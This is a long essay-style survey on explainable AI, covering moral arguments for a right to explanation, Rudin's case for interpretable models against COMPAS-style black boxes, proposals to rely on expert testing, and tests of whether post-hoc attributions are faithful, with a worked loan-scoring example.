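Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation, which may not be the ones the bank's software could most easily produce. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. The bank would tell the loan applicant that it scores income, missed payments and years at the current address, and why it thinks these matter. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to achieve the result that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from a counterfactual about the model, so the explanation would include staying at one address only if staying made people more likely to repay.

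The fifth premise faces a dilemma. A complete account of a complex model would be useless to most applicants, while a simple one might leave out what mattered. The bank could write a separate account for each applicant, but Vredenburgh thinks this would cost too much. She proposes that decision-makers describe the rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help them use the description.

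She illustrates the value of a general description with an Australian algorithm for detecting overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and issued a debt notice if their benefits looked too high for the resulting fortnightly income. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the notices were often wrong. When campaigners publicised the method, people could correct errors without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

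Her case for experts draws on a pilot programme in Indiana that automated welfare decisions. Claimants received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason for a refusal. Previously they could call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An expert who deals with many people can also notice patterns that no single claimant could see.

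How much detail people should get depends on the stakes. Vredenburgh would require nothing for trivial decisions. For serious decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure if people had no chance to learn how to comply with it. She allows more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs. US law already makes a similar distinction. Lenders must give the main reasons for every refusal, but under discrimination law employers must justify their hiring methods only when there is evidence of unfairness. Applicants would also need less detail about any one scoring model if the government made banks use several different ones.

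The weakest part of this answer is the assumption that complex models have accurate simple descriptions. Vredenburgh says that computer scientists can already produce such descriptions cheaply, for example by training a simpler model with explicit rules to imitate the original and checking that the two agree on new cases. But if the models agree on only most cases, the applicant cannot tell whether they agree on hers. Neither can the free expert, unless the bank gives him access to the original. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading description could give people an illusion of understanding. In that case, her argument supports avoiding black boxes for the most serious decisions rather than explaining them.

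She also admits that explanations are sometimes the wrong remedy. An explanation achieves little without an appeals process. And if people desperately need advice on how to obtain a scarce good, it may be better to create more ways of obtaining it.

### Power that the public can check

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person a decision is about. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community.

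He begins with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power. For example, COMPAS, a commercial program, helps American courts decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Its maker's chief executive could tell the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another and so affect bail decisions in dozens of places at once. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

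Lazar holds that good results are normally not enough to justify such power. Its holders must also use it legitimately, which means within limits, by known rules, and in a way that lets others hold them to account. They must also have authority, which means that the people subject to the power have authorised them to use it. He argues that neither is possible in secret. In his example, a town uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, they start ordering people to pick up rubbish, but none of them can prove that the town appointed them. Lazar concludes that the town gave them no authority. Authority exists only if people can check it, and they can check it only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

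Lazar mostly has in mind explanations of procedure, including which rules a system applied, what data it relied on, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the important choices. He also discusses the Australian benefits algorithm, but draws a different lesson from it. He thinks the important discovery was that the government was applying a rule it had no right to apply, which gave every citizen grounds for complaint, whether or not they had received a debt notice.

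Because the obligation is to the public, Lazar does not require an explanation of every decision. The powerful must be able to give explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could use to check their conduct. If publishing an explanation would let people cheat the system, or would help an enemy in war, the powerful can explain themselves privately to the public's representatives. A bank could meet this requirement by showing a regulator its formula and records, without telling the refused applicant anything.

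Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar accepts the example but doubts that it generalises. Researchers can verify a treatment in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A company or government department that makes predictions about people may offer none of these safeguards. This is a good answer for bail decisions, but his argument also allows a black box where all three safeguards are present.

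Banks are a difficult case for Lazar. He holds private companies to much the same standards as the state when they govern on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law. A company that merely operates with the public's permission must be able to show that it has that permission, but he says the standards of legitimate procedure may not apply to it. An ordinary lender seems to be this second kind of company, although Lazar mentions credit decisions as an example of the power that worries him. A loan applicant therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation under Vredenburgh's argument than under Lazar's.

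### A rule and the reasons for it

Zerilli says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most XAI research treats explanation as a way to find out whether a decision was justified. Describing the model may not be enough for this, and Selbst and Barocas argue that such research often leaves out a step.

They distinguish two problems. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if they can understand the rules but cannot see why the rules should hold. Post-hoc methods and interpretable models address only inscrutability. The bank's formula is clear, for example, but it contains no reason for awarding two points per year at an address.

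People usually fill this gap with intuition. Doctors who saw that a model associated asthma with surviving pneumonia knew enough about asthma to reject the idea. Selbst and Barocas ask what they would have done if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. There is no obvious explanation for a link between skin cancer and pneumonia, but the link could still be real. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of, and intuition is worst at judging those patterns.

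People can also be too easily satisfied by an explanation that fits their intuition. In a well-known example, an explanation showed that a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. This seems to make sense because wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect that the story would have sounded just as convincing if it had been the huskies. In another case, a company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Its chief analytics officer explained that they must be people who make informed choices, which is plausible but only a guess.

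They are also wary of explanations that tell applicants how to get a better result. Such explanations are valuable, but they take the bank's rules for granted and leave it to the applicant to adapt.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how they developed a model. The records should cover the designers' initial aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how the institution uses its outputs. A lender might design a credit score to minimise defaults or to maximise profit, and in the second case it might lend to riskier customers at a higher rate. The applicant's refusal at 41 points could depend on that choice, but she would not discover this from the formula.

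Vredenburgh thinks that a decision-maker who has described its rules only has to add why they are appropriate. That is harder when a training procedure found the rules, because a bank may have no reason for a particular rule except that it fits past data. Documentation can show why the bank chose that data and that aim, but it cannot establish that the result is fair, since careful people with good records can still adopt an unfair rule.

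### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Before the bank had a model, a loan officer may have refused people because she disliked the look of them, and given some other reason. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics of AI often ask more of machines than anyone asks of people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

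Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with research on human judgment. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Judges are about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity, and higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues still support some form of legal right to an explanation from machines. They object to the demand to inspect a system's inner workings, which they fear could keep better systems out of medicine and law because people cannot follow every step. They think a machine should only have to give the kind of reasons that people give, such as which factors counted for most and what would have changed the outcome.

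Lazar replies that institutions can explain a decision without reading anybody's mind. An official can state what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who gave her the power to decide, even if she does not fully understand her own motives. This answers the objection to his own argument. The objection does not defeat Vredenburgh's argument either, since it requires rules and reasons rather than inner workings and applies to human officials as well. She adds that explaining algorithms takes fewer resources, so the requirements for them should be at least as strict.

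The second premise is doubtful in any case. If people explain their decisions badly, the right response may be to demand better explanations from them rather than accept the same fault in machines. If the loan officer's stated reasons are unreliable because she made them up afterwards, that does not excuse a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes a model. The bank can also test a model in ways it cannot test an officer, such as by running the same application again with a different address.

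A single algorithm can decide about millions of people, which may be a reason to treat machines more strictly. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind everybody, and that the standard should depend on the stakes rather than on whether a person or a machine decides. Lazar could accept this and still ask for more transparency from COMPAS than from any one bail judge, because more is at stake. Zerilli and colleagues also concede that a stricter standard would probably be right for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard in two kinds of situation.

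Psychology may explain why people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than humans. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute people's greater concern about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, public demand for explainable AI is weak evidence that machines deserve stricter treatment. The arguments from self-advocacy and power are unaffected because they do not rely on public opinion.

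### What would count against an obligation

Vredenburgh's conclusion is moral, but some of her premises can be tested against evidence. According to the fourth premise, people who know the rules and the reasons behind a decision will be better able to challenge mistakes and plan for next time than people who have only the result, or only some evidence of unfairness. This would be false if refused applicants could do no more with an explanation than without one, even with expert help, or if auditors corrected just as many bad decisions without giving applicants any explanation. The fifth would be false if simple descriptions of complex models were often inaccurate, or if accurate ones were too expensive.

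If Lazar is right, citizens and their representatives cannot tell from a system's outputs alone whether its owner is using power properly. An auditor who tested the outputs might well find out whether the system treated similar people alike, but she would not learn who chose the rules or whether they had the right to do so. His argument therefore supports explaining the institution more strongly than explaining the model.

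Evidence has the least bearing on the view that an explanation is simply a mark of respect. Selbst and Barocas take this view seriously, but find it hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness, and say that it gives little guidance on what to explain. They connect it with research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated properly. If explanations of algorithmic decisions had the same effect, this would show that people value them. But a bank could get the same effect with a false explanation, and someone who believes that the bank owes the applicant the truth would not think it had met that obligation. Opponents have to answer this belief with a moral argument, as *No right to an explanation* does when it denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation.

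## Two cases against explaining black boxes: simpler models and testing

The refused applicant needs an explanation only because the bank scored her with a model she cannot read. Some critics of explainable AI think the bank should have used a model that people can read. Others would accept a black box if qualified people had tested it thoroughly. Both groups object to the usual compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation for the people who depend on it.

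### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same model, and a bank could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the bank needs both, the explanation must be wrong about some applications. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

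The bank could catch some of these errors by running the explanation model on the same application and checking that it also refuses the loan. An explanation that matches the decision but gives the wrong reason is much harder to catch. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants for American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a simple formula that used race to approximate COMPAS scores, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, a formula containing race could reproduce the scores fairly well and still misdescribe how COMPAS computes them.

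Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. A heat map shows which parts of a photograph a network relied on, but not how it used them. Rudin prints two such maps for the same picture of a dog, one as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

A bank might accept these problems if its black box were much more accurate than any simpler model, but Rudin argues that it usually isn't. When data is limited, many different models will usually predict about equally well. She calls this group of models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. In support, Rudin points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She offers this argument as a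 theory of why simple, accurate models might be common, so it gives a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee finding it.

She concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She considers a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

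The equally accurate models in the Rashomon argument can disagree about particular people, so one might refuse the applicant and another approve her. Accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, but somebody still has to justify that choice to the people it hurts.

### Three rules against COMPAS

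Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

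It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how it works. Rudin is one of the colleagues. The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest cost, where

cost = share of cases the list gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

The number *λ* is the penalty for each rule in a list. Angelino and colleagues mostly used 0.005 for this problem, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. Because trying every possible list would take far too long, CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. It drops an unfinished list, along with every list that could grow from it, once it can prove that none of them will beat the best one so far. It finishes with a proof that no other list made from the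 same conditions has a lower total of error and rule penalties on the training data. The proof does not extend to new defendants or to other kinds of model.

To compare the lists with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They divided the records into ten parts. In each of ten rounds, they derived a list from nine parts and tested it on the remaining one. The lists varied slightly between rounds. The researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge.

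| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

The difference is much smaller than the variation between tests. None of eight other learning algorithms, including complex ones such as random forests, did better by a statistically significant margin. A list that used only age and previous offences was also about as accurate.

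These predictions are poor. About 46% of the people in the records faced a new charge, so predicting "no" every time would have been right in 54% of cases. Angelino and colleagues accept that the available data do not support highly accurate predictions. The rule list therefore matches COMPAS at a task nobody does well, which is little evidence that simple models can match complex ones at tasks where complex models do very well.

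COMPAS is also an unusual black box because, according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. The comparison is thus good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but the result for random forests is better evidence that readable models can match complicated ones. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists problems with secrecy itself: possible violations of defendants' right to due process, the difficulty of checking that a score used the correct inputs, and the lack of independent guarantees of fairness or performance.

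Checking the inputs matters because COMPAS needs more than 130 of them. If people mistype 1% of entries, as Rudin supposes, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge who can read the model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

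The rule lists did not remove the racial disparity that had led ProPublica to investigate. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although race was not among their inputs. Angelino and colleagues point to the records, in which Black defendants were, on average, younger than white defendants and had more previous crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). They claim only that a model's fairness is easier to argue about when everyone can read the model, not that their lists are fair.

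### What a readable model costs

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. She says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones once such data is properly prepared.

One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and her own team won a prize with one. She also helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable models led to larger gains in that project because the team could read them, notice mistakes in the data and correct them.

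Most of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators, and it dates from 2018 or earlier. Dressel and Farid provide some outside support. Angelino and colleagues report that the pair later matched COMPAS with a simple formula containing only age and previous convictions. But in 2025 Martens and colleagues still described black boxes such as random forests as the state of the art for structured data. A few datasets cannot settle the general question, but a bank can answer it for its own case by building both kinds of model and comparing them, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

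A small difference in accuracy may still matter. If the bank's black box judged 90% of applications correctly and its points system 89.5%, the points system would make 50 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. A lender might accept that in return for a model its staff could check, but a hospital might not if each mistake were a missed tumour. Rudin's stricter rule does not apply here, because the models are not equally accurate.

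Readable models also take more work. Somebody has to decide what counts as readable for the task, and finding the best simple model can be a hard computing problem. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and removing variables while building a medical points system by hand. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model would do serious harm, but admits that many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

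Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's answer is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its decision, so the comparisons it displays are part of the computation. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which her colleagues built them. However, while a person can see that the network scored two heads as similar, the layers that compute the similarity are as hard to follow as those of any other network.

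Rudin herself has conceded, in a paper written with Moshkovitz and others, that language models are an exception. For now, anyone who wants a chatbot has to accept a black box, though Afroogh and colleagues hope that research on the insides of language models may someday make it possible to build one whose reasoning people can follow.

### Testing in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always accepted black boxes. Doctors often cannot explain how or why a treatment works, and patients do not suffer for it. One of his examples is lithium, which doctors prescribe although nobody can explain why it helps. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. London cares about accuracy that experiments have established. *Diffused responsibility* adds that he puts such validation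 ahead of explainability, and that he thinks interpretable systems can also deceive people or do harm.

Krishnan reached a similar position in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as detecting discrimination, and Krishnan argues that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways. A regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination, for instance, can compare its decisions about different groups without knowing how the model works. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend rigorous validation of medical AI, including on data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of its use.

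Ghassemi later joined Afroogh and colleagues in a 2026 position paper that proposes how to put the preference for testing into practice. They distinguish trust, a psychological state, from reliance, which requires only that a system perform consistently and that somebody can verify its outputs. In their scheme, qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Panels of experts set the standards for each field, certify how the system performs under controlled conditions, and record its accuracy in different settings. Other experts can challenge the results. Ordinary users then rely on the system because they trust the professionals who verified it, much as patients take a prescribed drug without knowing how it works.

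In the loan example, independent credit specialists would test the bank's model on past applications, find out where it fails and certify it for particular uses. The loan officer would learn when she may rely on the score, but neither she nor the applicant would learn how the bank computed it.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue against keeping the explanations and having experts check them, because an expert's approval does not make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would only lend authority to misinformation. They think verification is even more necessary for AI agents, which choose their own tools and the order in which to use them. An explanation produced afterwards will oversimplify what several agents did together, whereas a secure log would record it.

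They also offer a logical argument, which begins like Rudin's. If a second model explains a black box completely, nobody needs the black box. If it explains the black box only partly, they say, a third model must explain how the first two are related, a fourth must explain the third, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is weak because a bank, for example, doesn't need a third model to see how a partial explanation relates to its model. It can run both on the same applications and measure how often they agree, and for which applicants.

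### What Afroogh and colleagues leave alone

Despite its broad title, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticises only one use of post-hoc explanations of complex systems, which is to help end-users contest an output or decide how far to trust it. Afroogh and colleagues count regulators and doctors as end-users, as well as the public. Their criticism does not cover models that are interpretable by design, or transparency in general.

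Afroogh and colleagues also exclude debugging from their objection. Developers may go on using LIME, SHAP and mechanistic interpretability to find faults in a model or steer its behaviour, under the name "model-centered interpretability". Afroogh and colleagues object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision or as facts about the world. Rudin similarly would call most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

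With these exclusions, the engineers in the loan example keep nearly all their tools, and the loss falls almost entirely on the loan officer, the applicant and the regulator. DARPA's programme and the moral arguments for explanation were mainly about giving explanations to these three.

### Replies to both cases

Some defenders of post-hoc methods accept that every explanation these methods produce is an approximation, but deny that this matters. Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares these explanations to the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. For example, physicists sometimes treat gas molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but it explains why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside.

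The comparison with idealised models in physics answers the claim that an explanation is worthless unless it is perfect, but it does not show that any particular explanation is good enough. Physicists know roughly when their idealisation becomes inaccurate, for instance at very high pressure, but a loan officer seldom knows which applicants a surrogate model misdescribes. The comparison therefore holds only for explanation methods that someone has tested for faithfulness.

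Testing also has limits, because a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. Rudin describes a network built to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues discovered that it was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine rather than anything in the patient's lungs. Testing on more images from the same machines would not have exposed this, and the network's accuracy could have dropped when a hospital bought new equipment. Certification suits drugs better, because a drug is the same substance in every hospital.

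Supporters of testing can answer that the remedy is to test in more hospitals. That would reveal a drop in accuracy but not its cause, and it would help only with differences that the testers had thought of. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. This is a notable concession from her, because it means that an imperfect explanation can sometimes expose a serious fault. Afroogh and colleagues can easily accept this because they allow developers to use such explanations.

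A system can also pass every test and still wrong somebody. A certificate for COMPAS would not help a defendant whose form contained a typing error. He would need to know what the program had recorded about him and how much it mattered. *“Just” accuracy?* argues more broadly that a fair procedure for allocating scarce hospital treatment requires explanations as well as accurate results. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers disputes over ending treatment, which often arise because families do not know whether the reason is that treatment is hopeless or that resources are short. Greater accuracy might make up for some opacity, but a more accurate prognosis would not tell families which reason the doctors had.

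Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies to London's lithium example by arguing that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even when the AI is reliable. He would allow black boxes for patients in desperate situations, and for suggestions that the doctor can confirm independently, like a spellchecker's. The comparison with opaque human judgment has a similar weakness because, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes, patients can at least question a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them.

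Afroogh and colleagues recognise several risks in their plan. Experts bring the biases of their disciplines, they may be too few to test everything, and powerful interests may capture them. On contested subjects such as Covid-19, they may disagree because their values differ. People without access to a certified expert, likely including refused applicants, could also lose out.

A different objection to readable models is that everybody may be able to read a rule that nobody can justify. Rudin mentions an easily followed points system, designed by the criminologist Burgess in 1928, that raised a prisoner's predicted risk of violating parole if he was a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". The rule list that rivals COMPAS has a milder form of the same problem. It predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no previous offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record.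 The only reason for the difference is that it fits the data from Broward County, and a court that acted on it would be treating the man worse because of his age and sex. Rudin can fairly reply that critics could make this objection only because they could read the list, but the objection still needs an answer, as Selbst and Barocas argued about inscrutable and nonintuitive models.

### Where the critics disagree

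Rudin and the supporters of testing draw opposite lessons from medicine. London, and Afroogh and colleagues, take it as proof that people can safely rely on what they do not understand. Rudin sees a trend in medicine towards "blind acceptance" of black boxes. She says that a hospital that trusts a medical AI system must also trust that the training data were complete and correctly processed. She adds that the company selling the system may profit without answering for individual errors.

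They also differ over who has to understand a model. Rudin wants judges to be able to read it, so that they can combine it with what they know about the case. Afroogh and colleagues think that most users never need to understand it, provided that experts they trust have verified the outputs. They would still disagree about this even if testing worked perfectly.

In practice they are closer than this suggests. Rudin's stricter rule would permit a black box where no interpretable model is as accurate, though she says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Afroogh and colleagues say simple models could be preferred where they perform adequately. If the bank's points system predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, Rudin would require the points system, and Afroogh and colleagues would have no reason to object. London's argument supports a black box over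 a readable model only if the black box is more accurate, so how widely it applies depends on how often that is true.

Interpretable models cannot yet replace language models, so the disagreement about them concerns post-hoc methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, ask for post-hoc methods with clearer aims and better tests. Afroogh and colleagues would keep such methods for developers and give everyone else outputs that experts have verified.

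## Whether explanations are true to the model

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, and much of Afroogh and colleagues' objection, holds only if such explanations are often wrong about the model. With a neural network, unlike the bank's loan formula, nobody has the right answer to compare an explanation with, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Most of these tests are for feature attributions. For a photograph, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores.

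### Four kinds of test

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two experiments on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise the shuffled labels, so it got over 95% of them right but did no better than chance on new pictures.

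Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests, and so did a coarser method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Such maps may have seemed convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird".

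Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues found that its result depended on how they measured similarity. After randomising several layers, they could still make out the bird in the maps, and the maps stayed similar to the originals on a measure that ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the similarity vanished almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

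A method that fails the test is useless for debugging, because a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned cannot reveal that it learned something wrong. Passing shows much less, since a method that produced different nonsense for every set of weights would also pass.

A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. But *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change only because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on.

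*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers delete the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from every picture, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, when pixels were deleted in the order given by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Deleting pixels in the order given by GradCAM affected accuracy much more.

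In the same experiment, smoothing another method's maps raised that method's score to about GradCAM's level, which is a reason to doubt the test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a later test called ROAD. A method may therefore score well partly because its maps are blurry.

Retraining also replaces the model that people wanted to understand. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR shows which inputs matter in the data more than which inputs a particular network uses. Suppose the bank's records contained both monthly and yearly income, and its formula used only the monthly figure. If an engineer deleted the monthly figure and retrained the model, the new model would use the yearly one and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that monthly income had not mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability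 Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Researchers can test an explanation method by creating data in which they know which inputs are related to the outcome, training a model on it, and checking whether the method picks out those inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes several such datasets, including brain scans with artificial lesions added. A failure on this test is hard to dismiss, but a method that passes may still fail on real data. The test also assumes that a good model would use only the inputs related to the outcome, which is not always true.

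Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that these tests measure different things and that none covers every aspect of faithfulness. A method can therefore pass one test and fail another without either test being wrong. Anyone who calls a method faithful should also say which test it passed.

### Two correct attributions of one refusal

Two explanations can disagree even though both are true. In the loan example, the bank compared the applicant with the average applicant and found that income lowered her score the most. It could instead compare her with people who only just passed. Suppose these people earn €2,600 a month on average, have missed no payments and have lived at their address for one year. They score 52 − 0 + 2 = 54, 13 points more than her 41.

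| Input | Share of the gap, compared with the average applicant | Share of the gap, compared with people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −10 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −7.5 | −15 |
| Years at address | −4 | +4 |
| Total | −21.5 | −13 |

The main reason is now the missed payment, and her years at the address count in her favour. The formula and the applicant are the same, and the arithmetic is right in both columns. The first column shows why she is behind the average applicant, and the second shows why she is behind people who barely got a loan, which is probably closer to what she wants to know. But if the bank tells her only that income was "the main reason", she cannot tell which comparison it made, or that another would have given a different answer.

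### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were concerned when the methods gave different top inputs, a different order or opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures, which the table below applies to the two attributions of the loan refusal. The first four rows use the top two inputs from each attribution, and the last two use all three.

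| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that are in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
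| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of inputs in the same order | 1/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered defendants with COMPAS scores and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data, which had 20 inputs, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

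For pictures, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, scored single pixels, and their rankings were practically unrelated (0.001).

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. They often chose a method for its theory or recent publication, or because its explanation matched their intuition, which is a sign of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half followed personal rules of thumb and another 36% described no way of resolving them. The study's widely quoted figure of 86% combines these two groups,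 which total about 12 people.

Krishna and colleagues reasonably worry that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations, but disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. The two loan attributions score badly on all six measures of agreement, yet both are exactly right. One data scientist complained that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, but even opposite signs can be harmless. In the bank's formula, LIME would give years at the address a weight of +2 because more years raise the score, while SHAP would give it −4 because the applicant has fewer years than average.

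Some disagreement does come from error. SHAP usually estimates its figures from a random sample, so two runs on the same application can produce different lists of important inputs, as in an example from Martens and colleagues. The model, the applicant and the question are the same in both runs, so at least one list must be inaccurate. Running the method for longer should reduce this error, but it would not reconcile methods that answer different questions.

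*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so more agreement is not evidence that the explanations are more faithful to the model.

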